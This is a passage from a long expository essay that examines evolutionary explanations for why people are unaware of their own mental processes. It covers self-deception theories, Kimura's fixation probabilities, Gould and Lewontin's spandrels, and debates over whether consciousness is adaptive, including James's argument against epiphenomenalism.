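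The results are good evidence that people become overconfident when it benefits them, and that overconfidence helps them persuade others. Whether this is self-deception is disputed. In a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's article, Steven Pinker (2011) argued that self-deception requires two representations, one accurate and one inaccurate. A person who overrates themselves but has only the inaccurate one is mistaken, not self-deceived. He accepted that false beliefs could help people deceive an audience, but not that they are a good way to motivate oneself. An animal that is too timid would do better to act despite lower odds of success than to misjudge the odds.

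Von Hippel and Trivers think people can deceive themselves by avoiding the truth, so that they never store it. That may be enough to persuade others. But in that case the theory explains why the mind lacks some information, rather than why we are unaware of information it has. People who avoid the truth can also be harmed by being wrong. Someone who sincerely overrates their own strength will pick fights and lose them. Storing the truth unconsciously, where it could still guide behaviour, would reduce this harm, but there is little evidence that people commonly do so.

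Another criticism is that liars may not need to deceive themselves. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If listeners are that bad at catching liars, believing one's own lies brings little advantage. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that in most such experiments strangers judge unimportant lies and cannot ask questions, whereas our ancestors lied to people who had known them for years and could check what they said. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the experiments that are easiest to run provide little evidence about the conditions in which self-deception would have evolved.

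Robert Kurzban, another commentator, thought it was wrong to describe any of this as a self deceiving itself. If the mind consists of many specialised parts, the part that speaks need not have all the information that other parts use, and is sometimes better off without it. This description makes useful ignorance much less paradoxical, but also harder to tell from ordinary ignorance, because the speaking part would lack most information anyway. The best evidence for the self-deception theory would be a case where people normally know some fact about themselves but lose track of it when hiding it would benefit them.

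### Self-knowledge borrowed from reading others

Evolution may never have produced an ability to observe mental processes. *The evolution of self-knowledge* (Carruthers, Fletcher and Ritchie, 2012) compares two accounts of how people came to know their own minds. On one, natural selection favoured self-knowledge because it helped people monitor and control their own thinking. On the other, people first evolved an ability to read other people's minds and then turned it on themselves. The paper concludes that the evidence currently favours the second account.

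This would explain why, as Carruthers holds, people have to work out their own thoughts from clues such as inner speech. According to a review of his book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people know directly what they are seeing, hearing or imagining, and some of what they currently feel or want, but have to infer what they are judging, deciding, believing or intending. He exempts sight because the mindreading system has to receive visual information to interpret, say, a smile, and can then also produce the judgment "I am seeing someone smile".

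This account predicts that people will lack self-knowledge wherever their behaviour, circumstances and imagery give no clue to what their minds are doing. Parsing a sentence produces no inner speech about parsing, so people should know nothing about it. Where the clues are misleading, people should make the same kind of confident mistakes about themselves that they make about others, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have done. If self-knowledge evolved for monitoring one's own thinking, people should instead know most about the states and processes they could usefully correct. Repeating a syllable aloud interferes with inner speech, so one could test the accounts against each other by having people do this while they make choices. If people normally learn their priorities by listening to themselves think, they should become worse at reporting those priorities.

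The reviewer doubts that people need to interpret themselves to know what they believe. Someone who wonders whether they believe that whales are mammals can consider whether whales are mammals and, if the answer is yes, conclude that they believe it. Carruthers objects that if the answer comes silently, the person would need some inner sense to register that they had made a judgement. The reviewer replies that Carruthers does not think reasoning in general requires such a sense, so there seems to be no reason why this piece of reasoning should.

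The reviewer seems to have the stronger argument. But the method reveals only what a person believes. I can't learn how I came to classify whales as mammals by considering whales, let alone how my brain retrieved the fact. If we know our beliefs through this simple kind of reasoning, we should still expect to be unaware of the processes behind them.

As Dennett recounts, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1978 that self-consciousness developed as a way of forming hypotheses about other people's minds. On that view, people understand an angry neighbour partly because they can observe their own anger, so the ability to observe it must have come first. The biologist David McFarland suggested that creatures needed to represent their own behaviour once they began to tell each other about it. An animal's behaviour may come from many competing tendencies, but to tell others "I'm trying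 to catch fish" it has to describe that behaviour as having a single clear goal. It may then come to believe that this goal was guiding it all along.

In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) builds on this to claim that other people's need to know what is going on in our minds has shaped our own access to them. If so, people should be able to report the things others have reason to ask about. This fits ordinary experience fairly well. Friends and rivals want to know what someone saw, wants or plans to do, and people can usually tell them. People can't report how their brains parse a sentence, and hardly anyone wanted to know that before psychologists began to study it. But there is little direct evidence for the historical claim, and fitting facts that everyone already knew is only weak support.

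### Useless, costly, harmful or unavailable

These arguments are easy to confuse because they all lead us to expect people to be unaware of much of their own processing. They differ on what would happen if someone became aware of it. Suppose a person learned, through some new kind of training, to observe how their brain picks out a familiar face in a crowd.

- If such awareness is useless, because the result is enough, the person would recognise faces exactly as well as before.
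- If it is costly, they might recognise faces as well as before or better, but they would do worse at something else at the same time, such as following a conversation.
- If it is harmful in the way Beilock and Carr describe, they would get worse at recognising faces. If it is harmful in the way von Hippel and Trivers describe, recognition would be unaffected, but people who gained a similar view of their own motives would become less convincing.
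- If it was merely never available, the theory makes no prediction about the person's performance. Awareness might have been a great help to our ancestors, who lacked any means of getting it.

Unlike the others, the last possibility does not require awareness of processes to have had any disadvantage. It could also be true alongside one of them. For instance, brains may have lacked access to the early stages of vision from the start, and may also have had little to gain from such access.

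One argument need not cover every process. Awareness of the stages of seeing would plausibly have been useless or unavailable. Awareness is most likely to interfere with practised movements, and self-deception could at most explain ignorance of motives and failings. The reasons behind everyday choices are the hardest to match to an argument. Knowing them would often be useful, and the people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues could report many of their priorities when told to pay attention. Limited capacity explains such cases better than uselessness does, because people can find out a good deal about how they choose but usually have other things to think about.

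## What must be true for an evolutionary explanation of unawareness to work?

Most of the arguments that awareness of a process would have added little to survival have the same structure. For some mental process P, such as detecting edges or choosing muscle commands, the argument runs:

1. Awareness of P was a possible heritable variant. Some of our ancestors had it, or had more of it than others, and tended to pass it on to their children.
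2. Its benefit was smaller than its cost, counted in surviving offspring.
3. Natural selection therefore removed it, or never built it.

Each step needs its own evidence, and so far there is little for any of them.

### Evidence for each step

According to a checklist by the philosopher Robert Brandon, explaining a trait by natural selection ideally requires evidence of five things: that selection took place, why the environment favoured the trait, that offspring inherit it, how the population was structured, and which version of the trait came first. Amitani (2022), in *Do New Evolutionary Studies of Consciousness Face Similar Methodological Problems*, illustrates the checklist with plants that grow well on the edges of mines, where heavy metals in the soil poison most others.

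Biologists have nearly all of this for the plants. Non-tolerant plants can die at almost ten times the rate of tolerant ones, and the metal is the cause. Experiments show that tolerance is heritable. In at least one group of grasses, tolerant and non-tolerant plants flower at different times, so they seldom interbreed. Most of the pollution is recent, so tolerance must be the newer trait.

Theories of consciousness do worse on the same checklist. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt propose that consciousness arose in early vertebrates about 540 million years ago, when predators and prey were evolving better eyes. Amitani thinks they give a reasonable account of the environment and of which nervous systems came first, but finds almost nothing on differences in reproductive success or population structure. Explaining why people are unaware of a process is harder still, because the explanation has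 to account for the absence of awareness.

Studies of twins could provide evidence for the first step. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute to the trait. Neuroscience News' *Environment Shapes Emotional Cognitive Abilities More Than Genes* describes research on 57 identical and 48 fraternal pairs, who judged which way a cluster of dots was moving and rated their confidence. Differences in metacognition depended more on the twins' shared family environment than on their genes, though the sample was small and the task narrow. *Knowing Ourselves Together* reports that earlier twin studies did find a genetic contribution to how confident people generally are, but that nobody had yet used twins to study how well confidence tracks accuracy. It also considers whether people learn metacognition from their culture. If they do, differences in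 how well people know their own minds may come more from teaching than from genes, and natural selection would have had less genetic variation to act on.

Twin studies estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. They cannot help with a process that nobody is aware of, because heritability is undefined when everyone is the same. Low heritability today also would not show that our ancestors all had the same genes for a trait, because selection can remove the genetic variation it acts on.

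The philosopher Rose Novick explains in *One Kind of Adaptationism* why the first step matters. Asking why a trait evolved can mean asking why it evolved instead of other available variants, or instead of variants that were never available. Selection can explain only why a trait evolved instead of available variants, so it cannot explain why we lack a kind of awareness that was never available.

The second step requires comparing how many offspring our ancestors would have had with and without awareness of P, under the conditions in which they lived. Missed putts are only a distant proxy for number of offspring. The third step could have happened in two ways. Selection may have removed awareness of P, in which case some of our ancestors were more aware of P than we are. Or selection may have kept that awareness from evolving, in which case mutations that led towards it must have arisen and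 died out.

### Why "adds little" is not enough

Even if the first step is true and awareness of P made hardly any difference to survival, people could still have it by chance. Each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, so a gene variant can become more or less common by luck, a process called genetic drift. In the simplest case, a new variant eventually either disappears or spreads to everyone, and a useless variant sometimes spreads.

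In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962) worked out how often a new variant spreads to everyone. In a population of N breeding individuals there are 2N copies of each gene, because everyone carries two. A new mutation starts as one of these copies. If it has no effect on reproduction, it is as likely as any other copy to take over, so its chance is 1/(2N). If each copy raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction s, the chance is approximately 2s/(1 − e^(−4Ns)). Dividing the second chance by the first shows how many times as likely the variant is to spread as a neutral one:

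4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A negative s means that the variant costs more than it brings in. For a population of 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Advantage per copy (s) | Likelihood of spreading, compared with a neutral variant | Chance of spreading to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40 times | 1 in 500 |
| 0.00001 | 1.2 times | 1 in 16,500 |
| 0 | the same | 1 in 20,000 |
| −0.00001 | 0.8 times | 1 in 24,600 |
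| −0.001 | practically zero | practically zero |

If a variant has an advantage of 0.001, its carriers have 1,001 children for every 1,000 that others have. This makes the variant 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, but it still disappears 499 times out of 500. When the advantage or disadvantage is a hundred times smaller, the outcome is mostly luck. So if awareness of P did almost no good or harm, selection does not explain why a simple variant for it failed to spread.

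The argument therefore needs a net cost, but that cost can be small. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, wrote that drift becomes important at about Ns = 1, where N is the population size and s is the strength of selection. In a population of 10,000, that is a difference of one child in 10,000. A cost of that size makes a variant about 13 times less likely to spread than a neutral one, yet it is too small for any psychologist to detect in a laboratory. Experiments that find no harm or no benefit from awareness of a process therefore cannot rule out a cost or benefit that mattered in evolution.

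These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured s for any kind of self-awareness. Population size also matters greatly. Among a million breeding individuals, even an advantage of 0.00001 makes a variant 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. The formula also assumes that the advantage stays constant, but knowing one's own mind may help in some conditions and distract in others. Kimura shows that such fluctuations can cause a variant to disappear even though it is helpful on average. In one of his examples, the helpful variant already makes up 1 percent of gene copies, and its average advantage is a tenth of the variance in that advantage. It has only about a 3 percent chance of taking over, even in a very large population.

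The calculation also concerns a single mutation. A complex ability needs many, and drift is very unlikely to assemble them all. If awareness of P requires complex machinery, our ancestors would probably have lacked it unless selection favoured the steps towards it, so we may be able to explain its absence just by saying that those steps brought no benefit. If the machinery once existed but stopped being useful, selection would no longer have removed the mutations that damaged it. The claim that an ability adds little is therefore a better explanation for its absence when the ability is complex than when it is simple. Nobody knows how complex awareness of a process would have to be, and it might take only a few extra connections between existing parts of the brain.

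### Explanations other than selection

Gould and Lewontin wrote their paper because they thought biologists were too quick to invent a use for every trait. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Putting a dome on arches always leaves a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, wherever two arches meet at a right angle. Artists made use of the four spandrels by putting a mosaic of an evangelist in each, and the mosaics fit so well that the spaces might seem to exist for them.

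Biological traits can be by-products in the same way. A museum display suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin accept that it may have used them for something, but its ancestors had longer ones, and the front legs may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Unawareness of a process might also be a side effect of how the brain carries it out. If the quickest way to steer a hand is through circuits with few connections to the areas that control speech, people will be unable to describe the steering, even if selection never acted on their ability to describe it.

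Constraints on what can evolve may also explain unawareness. Selection can only work with the bodies and patterns of growth that a species already has. No mollusc flies, and humans are poorly suited to standing upright because so much of the body evolved for walking on four legs. Early stages of development are especially hard to change because an error there disrupts everything that follows. If the visual system forms early and much else depends on its layout, there may have been no workable way for people to evolve awareness of the first stages of visual processing.

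Traits can also acquire new uses. Many molluscs have a zigzag pattern in their shells, including clams that live buried where nothing can see it, so the pattern is probably a by-product of how shells grow. But in one flattened clam, the same pattern forms translucent windows that let light reach algae living inside the clam. Awareness could have a similar history. For example, inner speech might have begun as a side effect of preparing to talk and only later helped people keep track of their reasoning.

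We can't easily choose between such explanations when we can make any result fit a story about selection. Gould and Lewontin describe a biologist who placed a stuffed male bluebird near each of two nests while the resident male was away. Before the eggs were laid, the returning male attacked the model and, less often, his own mate. After they were laid, the attacks dwindled. The biologist concluded that males guard against infidelity while they can still lose offspring to it. But each male saw the same model three times and may have recognised it. The biologist could have checked this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers tried a similar experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers explained this by selection too, suggesting that females of that species were harder to replace.

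Explanations of unawareness can be just as flexible. A researcher can first find out whether people can report a process, then call awareness of it useful or useless to match. To avoid this, researchers have to use their theory to predict which processes people should be able to report before testing whether they can.

Some researchers think it reasonable to start from selection anyway. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views that they may have in mind:

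- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful and widespread that we can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of living things is biology's central problem and that selection solves it. This could be true even if selection were rare.
- Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for good design first, because that is a productive way to do research.

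A person can consistently hold any one of these views without the others. Godfrey-Smith suggests that Richard Dawkins often writes only as an explanatory adaptationist. Dawkins can accept that drift causes most genetic change at the molecular level, because the remaining change explains eyes and wings.

The argument about unawareness works only if something like the empirical view is true, at least for this case. The explanatory view gives it little support, because an inability to report a process does not look intricately designed, as an eye does. The methodological view is a good reason to ask what disadvantages awareness of a process would have had for our ancestors, but it does not make any particular answer true.

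Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing the empirical view by checking whether models that include only selection predict traits about as well as models that also include other factors. Novick objects that a selection-only model leaves out variants that were unavailable. If awareness of P is not among the options, the model will correctly predict that people lack it, however useful it would have been. Novick also argues that the three views are less independent in practice than in logic, because defenders of the other two end up relying on the explanatory view.

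### Three challenges

In *Consciousness at sea*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025) describes three challenges for any evolutionary account of consciousness. They also apply to evolutionary accounts of unawareness.

An evolutionary explanation of unawareness can go wrong by assuming that a trait is an adaptation, or that evolution is a march of progress. Biologists used to rank brains on a scale with the human cerebrum at the top, and for a long time this led them to underestimate birds, whose brains are built differently. Someone who sees human self-awareness as the latest stage of such progress may wonder why evolution stopped short of complete self-knowledge, as though it had been heading there. Mikhalevich allows that traits that are very complex or demand a lot from the organism probably have a function, since they would be unlikely to persist without one. But there is no independent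 evidence yet that consciousness is either. Arguments that awareness of mental processes would have demanded too much also lack such evidence.

A by-product explanation must show both why selection favoured the main trait and how development ties the by-product to that trait. Nobody has yet shown in this way that unawareness of a process follows from how the brain works.

The second challenge is measurement. If we knew what consciousness was for, we could look for it in species that evolved under conditions that favour it. But to find out what it is for, we first need to know which species have it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks researchers can escape this circle as physicists did with temperature, by improving their measurements and their concept together. Awareness of a mental process is harder to measure than experience in general, because even in humans, who can talk, researchers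 disagree about what they can conclude from a correct report of the process.

The third challenge is deciding what counts as one trait. Defining flight by the mechanics of a bird's wing would imply that bats and bees don't fly. One common approach groups features into a single trait if selection favoured them for the same job. Whether something is an adaptation can then depend on where biologists draw the trait's boundaries, as Mikhalevich shows using valence.

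### Valence and the colour of feathers

Valence is the goodness or badness of a mental state for the one who has it, such as the badness of a burn. Several theorists think it evolved to help animals choose what to do by putting different considerations on one scale, as when a hungry animal near a predator has to weigh food against danger. If they are right, valence is an adaptation, but whether experience is one too depends on how the two are related.

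On one view, valence is a felt quality, so any animal with valence has experience. On another, valence is a representation of how good or bad something is, which a brain could use without producing any feeling. The distinction matters for sea slugs, which have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that this circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. But if valence is a felt quality and the circuit produces it, the slug feels something, however few neurons the circuit has.

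Mikhalevich argues that the first view needs a further step to make experience part of the adaptation. If a quirk of development made all birds' feathers blue, birds would fly no better than they would with feathers of another colour, so blueness would not be part of the adaptation for flight. Defenders of the first view have to show that the feeling contributes to what valence does, as the hollowness of feathers contributes to flight.

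On the second view, the answer depends on how valence and experience are causally related. If valence produces experience and experience has no further effects, experience is a by-product. If the two work together, for instance in making complex decisions, they may form a single adaptive trait. Experience could also have begun as a by-product of valence and been put to use later.

The comparison with feathers is a weaker objection to the first view than it seems. A feather's colour can change without affecting the wing, but if valence is itself a feeling, an animal without that feeling has no valence to guide its choices. Defenders of the view would still have to show that the feeling, rather than the accompanying brain activity, guides those choices. Anyone who thinks consciousness is a by-product will deny that it does.

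Similar choices affect explanations of unawareness. The ability to tell that you chose a flat because the street was quiet would have been of doubtful value to our ancestors as a trait of its own. But it may be part of a broader ability to justify oneself to others, which could have been very valuable. Unawareness may not be a single trait either. Gould and Lewontin give the example of the chin, which looks like a distinct part but results from two growth regions in the jaw, so biologists who treat it as a separate trait get its history wrong. People's inability to report how they see, how they move and why they prefer one stocking to another may likewise have separate histories.

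### Why the inference does not run backwards

If awareness of P gave our ancestors no net advantage, a sound version of the argument would let us conclude that people lack that awareness. Even then, we could not conclude from people's unawareness of a process that it is unimportant. The argument compares ancestors who all had P, so it doesn't show how they would have fared without P.

Our unawareness of P is good evidence that awareness of it was useless only if mutations that would have produced that awareness had many chances to spread. Suppose such a mutation arose once, in a population of 10,000. Kimura's formula gives it a 99.995 percent chance of disappearing if it was neither useful nor harmful, and a 99.8 percent chance if it had an advantage of 0.001. Its absence today is almost equally likely either way, so it is hardly evidence at all. If the same mutation arose 1,000 separate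 times, the probability that it was lost every time would be about 95 percent for the useless version and 14 percent for the useful one. How many chances the mutation had is again a question about the first step.

Awareness that was useless to our ancestors could be useful now that we make many choices they never faced. Similarly, most plants can't tolerate high levels of metal in the soil, but that tolerance could be useful to them beside a mine.

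## Does the existence of consciousness show that it was useful?

People are conscious of a great deal, and evolution produced them, so one might infer that consciousness helped their ancestors survive. The psychologist William James gave the best-known version of this inference, in reply to scientists who thought that consciousness did nothing.

### Conscious automata

The most prominent of those scientists was the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), he argued that animals are "conscious automata". In his view, changes in their brains cause both their feelings and their behaviour, and the feelings cause nothing. He compared consciousness to the sound of a clock's bell, which the works produce but which does not move them, and, in a passage The Spectator quoted that November, to the whistle of a steam engine.

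Huxley thought the same was true of people. In his view, when someone decides to stand up, the feeling of deciding is only a sign of the brain state that makes them stand. He quoted the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet, who had imagined a machine that imitated everything a human body does, inside and out. Bonnet wrote that if this machine had a soul that watched its movements and believed it was causing them, the result would be a man.

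Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. It holds that the brain causes conscious experience, but experience has no effects of its own. Huxley claimed only that there was no proof that any state of consciousness moves the matter of the body. James thought evolution supplied some evidence that it does.

### James's reply

In *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, Klein (2019) separates two objections that James made. The general one is that if consciousness has no effects, it cannot help an animal reproduce, so natural selection cannot have favoured it. The philosopher Karl Popper later used much the same reasoning to conclude that Huxley was wrong. But as Frank Jackson pointed out in 1982, useless traits can evolve as by-products of useful ones. The general objection therefore shows only that epiphenomenalists cannot say consciousness evolved because natural selection favoured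 it.

James's other objection is harder to answer. It concerns pleasure and pain:

1. What helps us survive mostly feels good, and what harms us mostly feels bad. Suffocation, burns and hunger are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant.
2. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains this match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head under water, and James gave it four or five minutes to live.
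3. If feelings have no effects, selection cannot explain the match. An animal could find breathing agonising and burns delightful, and it would leave just as many young as long as its brain still made it breathe and avoid fire.
4. The match is therefore a reason to think that feelings affect behaviour.

James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not shared by everyone.

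Klein thinks critics have underestimated this argument because they assume that James forgot about by-products. In fact James often explained mental traits as by-products. One was the terror some people feel in high places. It varies enormously from person to person, and it does a climber more harm than good, so he doubted that selection had produced it. Klein finds three features in James's account of basic pleasures and pains that suggest the opposite verdict:

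- They form an inborn pattern. Breaking a leg hurts more than pulling out a hair, whatever culture a person grew up in.
- The pattern is systematically linked to brain states that register benefit or harm. More serious damage generally hurts more, and each need has its own feeling, such as thirst when the body is short of water.
- The pattern is practically universal among humans.

Biologists treat complexity and precision as signs of selection. For instance, an Australian triggerplant has a column that swings up and dabs pollen on a visiting insect. This mechanism works only if the column and petals have the right sizes and shapes. Klein argues that the fit between harm and pain is similarly precise, and that an accidental by-product would be unlikely to have such a precise fit.

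But a by-product can be precise if it depends on something precise. The whistle of a steam engine may get louder as the pressure rises, though nobody designed it as a gauge. Selection would have favoured brains that distinguish a broken leg from a pulled hair, because an animal should respond to them differently. If the strength of a feeling follows the strength of the brain's response, pains would be finely graded even if selection had never acted on the feelings themselves. The precision that Klein describes is good evidence that selection shaped the brain states, but weaker evidence that it shaped the feelings.

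### What the by-product answer leaves out

The epiphenomenalist's answer to James is essentially that selection favoured a brain state that registers a burn and pulls the hand away, and pain happens to accompany that state. This can explain why we feel something when burned, and perhaps why a worse burn produces a stronger feeling, but not why the feeling is unpleasant. If feelings have no effects, intense pleasure could have accompanied the same brain state, and the hand would have moved just as fast.

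An epiphenomenalist can say that a law of nature ties pain to brain states that cause avoidance, and pleasure to those that cause pursuit, but this doesn't explain why the law isn't the other way round. How surprising the match is depends on how many such laws there are. Suppose either arrangement was equally likely. If one law covers every feeling, the chance of getting the arrangement we have was one in two. If ten kinds of feeling each had a separate law, the chance that all ten would match was about one in a thousand. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

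In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, the philosopher Joseph Corabi (2014) argues that epiphenomenalism's rivals have the same difficulty. Interactionism holds that experiences are not physical but affect the brain. This alone does not imply that pain causes avoidance, because we can imagine a world in which pain attracts animals and pleasure repels them. Selection there would have favoured animals that found food painful. Physicalism holds that experiences are physical states, but we cannot infer from this alone that the brain state that causes avoidance is pain rather than pleasure. Physicalists can add that claim, but epiphenomenalists can add a law that predicts the match between feelings and behaviour equally well.

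Corabi also wanted to restate James's evidence in as much detail as possible, pairing each exact type of cut with an exact type of sensation and flinch. In *James's Evolutionary Argument*, William Robinson (2014) replies that this leaves out what James wanted to explain, because a list of cuts and sensations doesn't show which stimuli are harmful or which sensations are unpleasant. We also wouldn't expect selection to fix every detail, because once a cut hurts enough to make an animal withdraw, adjusting the pain further may bring little advantage.

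Robinson is not persuaded that James refuted epiphenomenalism, and he agrees with Corabi that physicalism may explain the match no better. But he thinks James's argument still obliges epiphenomenalists to explain the match some other way or show that their rivals cannot explain it. Corabi's inverted world goes a long way towards showing that they cannot. James needs feelings to have effects, but he also needs pain to be the sort of thing that drives animals away.

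### Does pain repel because of how it feels?

Most people would say it obviously is. Hedda Hassel Mørch (2017) develops that reaction into a theory in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*. On the phenomenal powers view, pain makes creatures try to avoid it because of how it feels, and pleasure attracts them for the same reason. Another motive can prevent this effect, as when someone puts up with the sting of cleaning a wound. If the view is right, Corabi's inverted world is impossible, and natural selection can explain the match in the way James thought.

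Mørch supports the view with a thought experiment. Maya was born unable to feel pain and has never learned that people avoid it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that anyone who felt the same would try to make it stop. She would not need to observe people's behavior to know this, though she would need to observe heavy objects falling to learn how fast they fall.

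It isn't clear that Maya learns this from the feeling alone. When the nail goes in, she presumably also feels an urge to pull her foot away, so she has already observed one of the effects she is supposed to predict. Mørch considers a related objection, that evolution or habit has merely taught us to associate pain with avoidance. Mørch replies that we can imagine other familiar causes having different effects, but cannot imagine something that feels like pain attracting people purely because of how it feels. Such a case is hard to imagine, but that is only limited evidence that it is impossible.

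People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say they feel pain but are not bothered by it. This would count against Mørch if their pain felt like everyone else's, but Mørch cites research suggesting that it lacks the unpleasant part of ordinary pain. This reply works only if researchers can identify that part without relying on whether people try to avoid it. Otherwise the claim that unpleasantness repels becomes true by definition. To avoid this, Mørch defines ordinary pain by pointing to the experience. If "pain" meant "whatever makes creatures avoid things", there would have been no match to explain.

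Mørch thinks the view may conflict with physicalism, because physics describes what things do, and no physical description seems to let anyone deduce an effect from a quality as Maya does. But if experiences are nonphysical causes, it is hard to see what they add, since physical causes already seem sufficient for every bodily movement. Mørch's preferred solution is Russellian monism, which holds that experience, or something like it, is the inner nature of the things that physics describes only by what they do.

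John Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James but argues that Mørch's account works only if the self has causal powers too. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (2024) concludes that physicalism, dualism and panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout nature) all fail to explain why our feelings seem so well adapted. How much James's argument proves therefore depends on what experience is, an unsettled question that evolutionary biology cannot answer.

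### Inferring usefulness from complexity

Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, try to avoid that question. Biologists sometimes conclude that an organ is an adaptation before they know what it does. For example, fish have a lateral line, a system of channels along the body in which many small organs connect to a nerve. Its structure was so intricate, and so constant within groups of fish, that biologists assumed it had a use before they found that it detects water currents and low-frequency sounds.

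So many coordinated parts are unlikely to have arisen by chance, and because they take energy to build, an organ with no use should deteriorate. The lateral line has disappeared in one genus of hagfish, which burrow in mud where little water flows past the skin. Some hagfish of another genus, which may burrow less, still have traces of it.

Nichols and Grantham argue that phenomenal consciousness has a similar structure. A person can see a couch, smell roses and have a toothache as parts of one experience. Brain damage can remove one kind of experience and leave the others. People with blindsight, who can make good guesses about things they report not seeing, still hear and feel normally. Researchers have reported similar conditions in touch and hearing. Some people who report seeing only in black and white can still distinguish some colours, and some who cannot consciously recognise faces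 can still make accurate guesses about them.

Nichols and Grantham suggest that in each case information reaches the brain but damage blocks its route into consciousness. Consciousness would then be a central system with many separate inputs, much like the lateral line. Such a system must take energy to build and maintain, so it is probably an adaptation and must have affected behaviour. Judging by its structure, its function may be to combine information from the different senses for use in reasoning and action.

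The inference about fish is sound, but its application to experience is doubtful. In *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?* (2009), Chuck Stieg questions whether the patients' symptoms reveal a separate system for consciousness. Losing one ability and keeping another does not prove that the two depend on different systems. For example, some people with brain damage can read words aloud without understanding them, but understanding may be the harder task for a single weakened system. Researchers usually look for other patients with the opposite pattern before they infer two systems, and Nichols and Grantham cite none.

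The symptoms also have other explanations. Stieg describes a review by the neuropsychologist Martha Farah, who distinguished three kinds of account. Consciousness may depend on a special brain system, on different systems working together, or on the quality of the signal within each system. No single account was best for every condition. Poor signals seem a real possibility in blindsight, because these patients' perception is far from normal even when they guess well. If damage only weakens a signal, consciousness needs no separate set of inputs.

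Stieg's other objection is more serious. Nichols and Grantham accept the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, and agree that blindsight cannot by itself show what experience is for, because patients with blindsight have also lost access to visual information for reasoning and deliberate action. Yet they then use blindsight and similar conditions as evidence that experience has its own complex system. If this evidence cannot separate the function of experience from that of access, it cannot separate their structures either.

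They anticipate something like this objection, and reply that anyone who thinks the complexity belongs only to access has to show that access depends on a different system from experience. But critics don't need to show that. Even if both depend on the same neurons, selection may have built that system to make information available, with experience as a side effect. The complexity argument gives good reason to think the brain's machinery for combining information is useful, but leaves open whether the experience is useful too.

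### Consciousness as a by-product or an accident

In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini (2015) propose that phenomenal consciousness may have arisen without being useful. They suggest it may be a by-product of complex brains, much as the blind spot is a by-product of the eye's wiring, or an accident that spread by genetic drift.

Their proposal does not require epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, because by-products usually do have effects. The human cortex is pinkish-grey, which affects how it reflects light, but its colour did not help our ancestors have more children. Consciousness could likewise affect what people do in ways that made no difference to survival. Epiphenomenalists do have to accept the proposal, since selection cannot favour something that has no effects.

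Robinson, Maley and Piccinini give three conditions for taking a trait to be a by-product, and they think consciousness meets all of them:

- It must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it. A by-product that could come apart from the useful trait has to be roughly harmless. One that cannot come apart may be harmful, as long as the useful trait makes up for it.
- Nobody should have both an obvious account of its benefits and a plausible account of how selection produced it.
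- There should be at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product of. Perhaps any system with enough tightly connected parts, or one that processes information in a certain way, is conscious as a matter of natural law.

These conditions make consciousness a candidate, but they are easy to meet. Whether something meets the second depends partly on how little we know about it. The lateral line would have come close to meeting it before anyone knew its function. The third requires only a hypothesis, and theirs does not yet predict which brains would be conscious.

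Consciousness seems less likely to be an accident than a by-product, because genetic drift seldom builds anything complex. Drift could realistically have produced consciousness only if this took just a small change to a brain that was already complex. If consciousness did spread by drift, according to the paper, it may not have reached everyone, and some people who behave normally might have no experiences at all.

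The three philosophers say that establishing their view would require a thorough account of how consciousness arises in the brain and whether it contributes to what the brain does. We do not have one. Complex brains are plainly useful, but the philosophers would also have to show that consciousness comes with them. That would require evidence that brains with certain abilities cannot develop without conscious experience, or at least that they could not easily have evolved without it.

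They also discuss tentative evidence against their view. During certain epileptic seizures, people seem to lose consciousness. They may continue to drive or play the piano, but they appear unable to make important decisions or form new plans. Perhaps deciding and planning require consciousness, but the seizure may instead disrupt consciousness and planning separately.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini argue that consciousness could be a side effect despite its importance to us, because people can care about things that did not help their ancestors survive or reproduce, such as watching films. This makes the by-product view less odd, but it is not evidence for it. Neither side can currently claim the default position, since consciousness could have evolved without being useful, and it may have had a use that nobody has agreed on yet.

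### How far a successful argument would reach

If James was right that pain evolved because it drives animals away from harm, then some experiences helped animals survive, but not necessarily all of them. His argument is about basic pleasures and pains, and Mørch is unsure whether experiences of colour, for example, have comparable powers. Brains that could produce useful feelings might also have produced other experiences as by-products. Feelings may also have developed beyond the use for which selection first favoured them.

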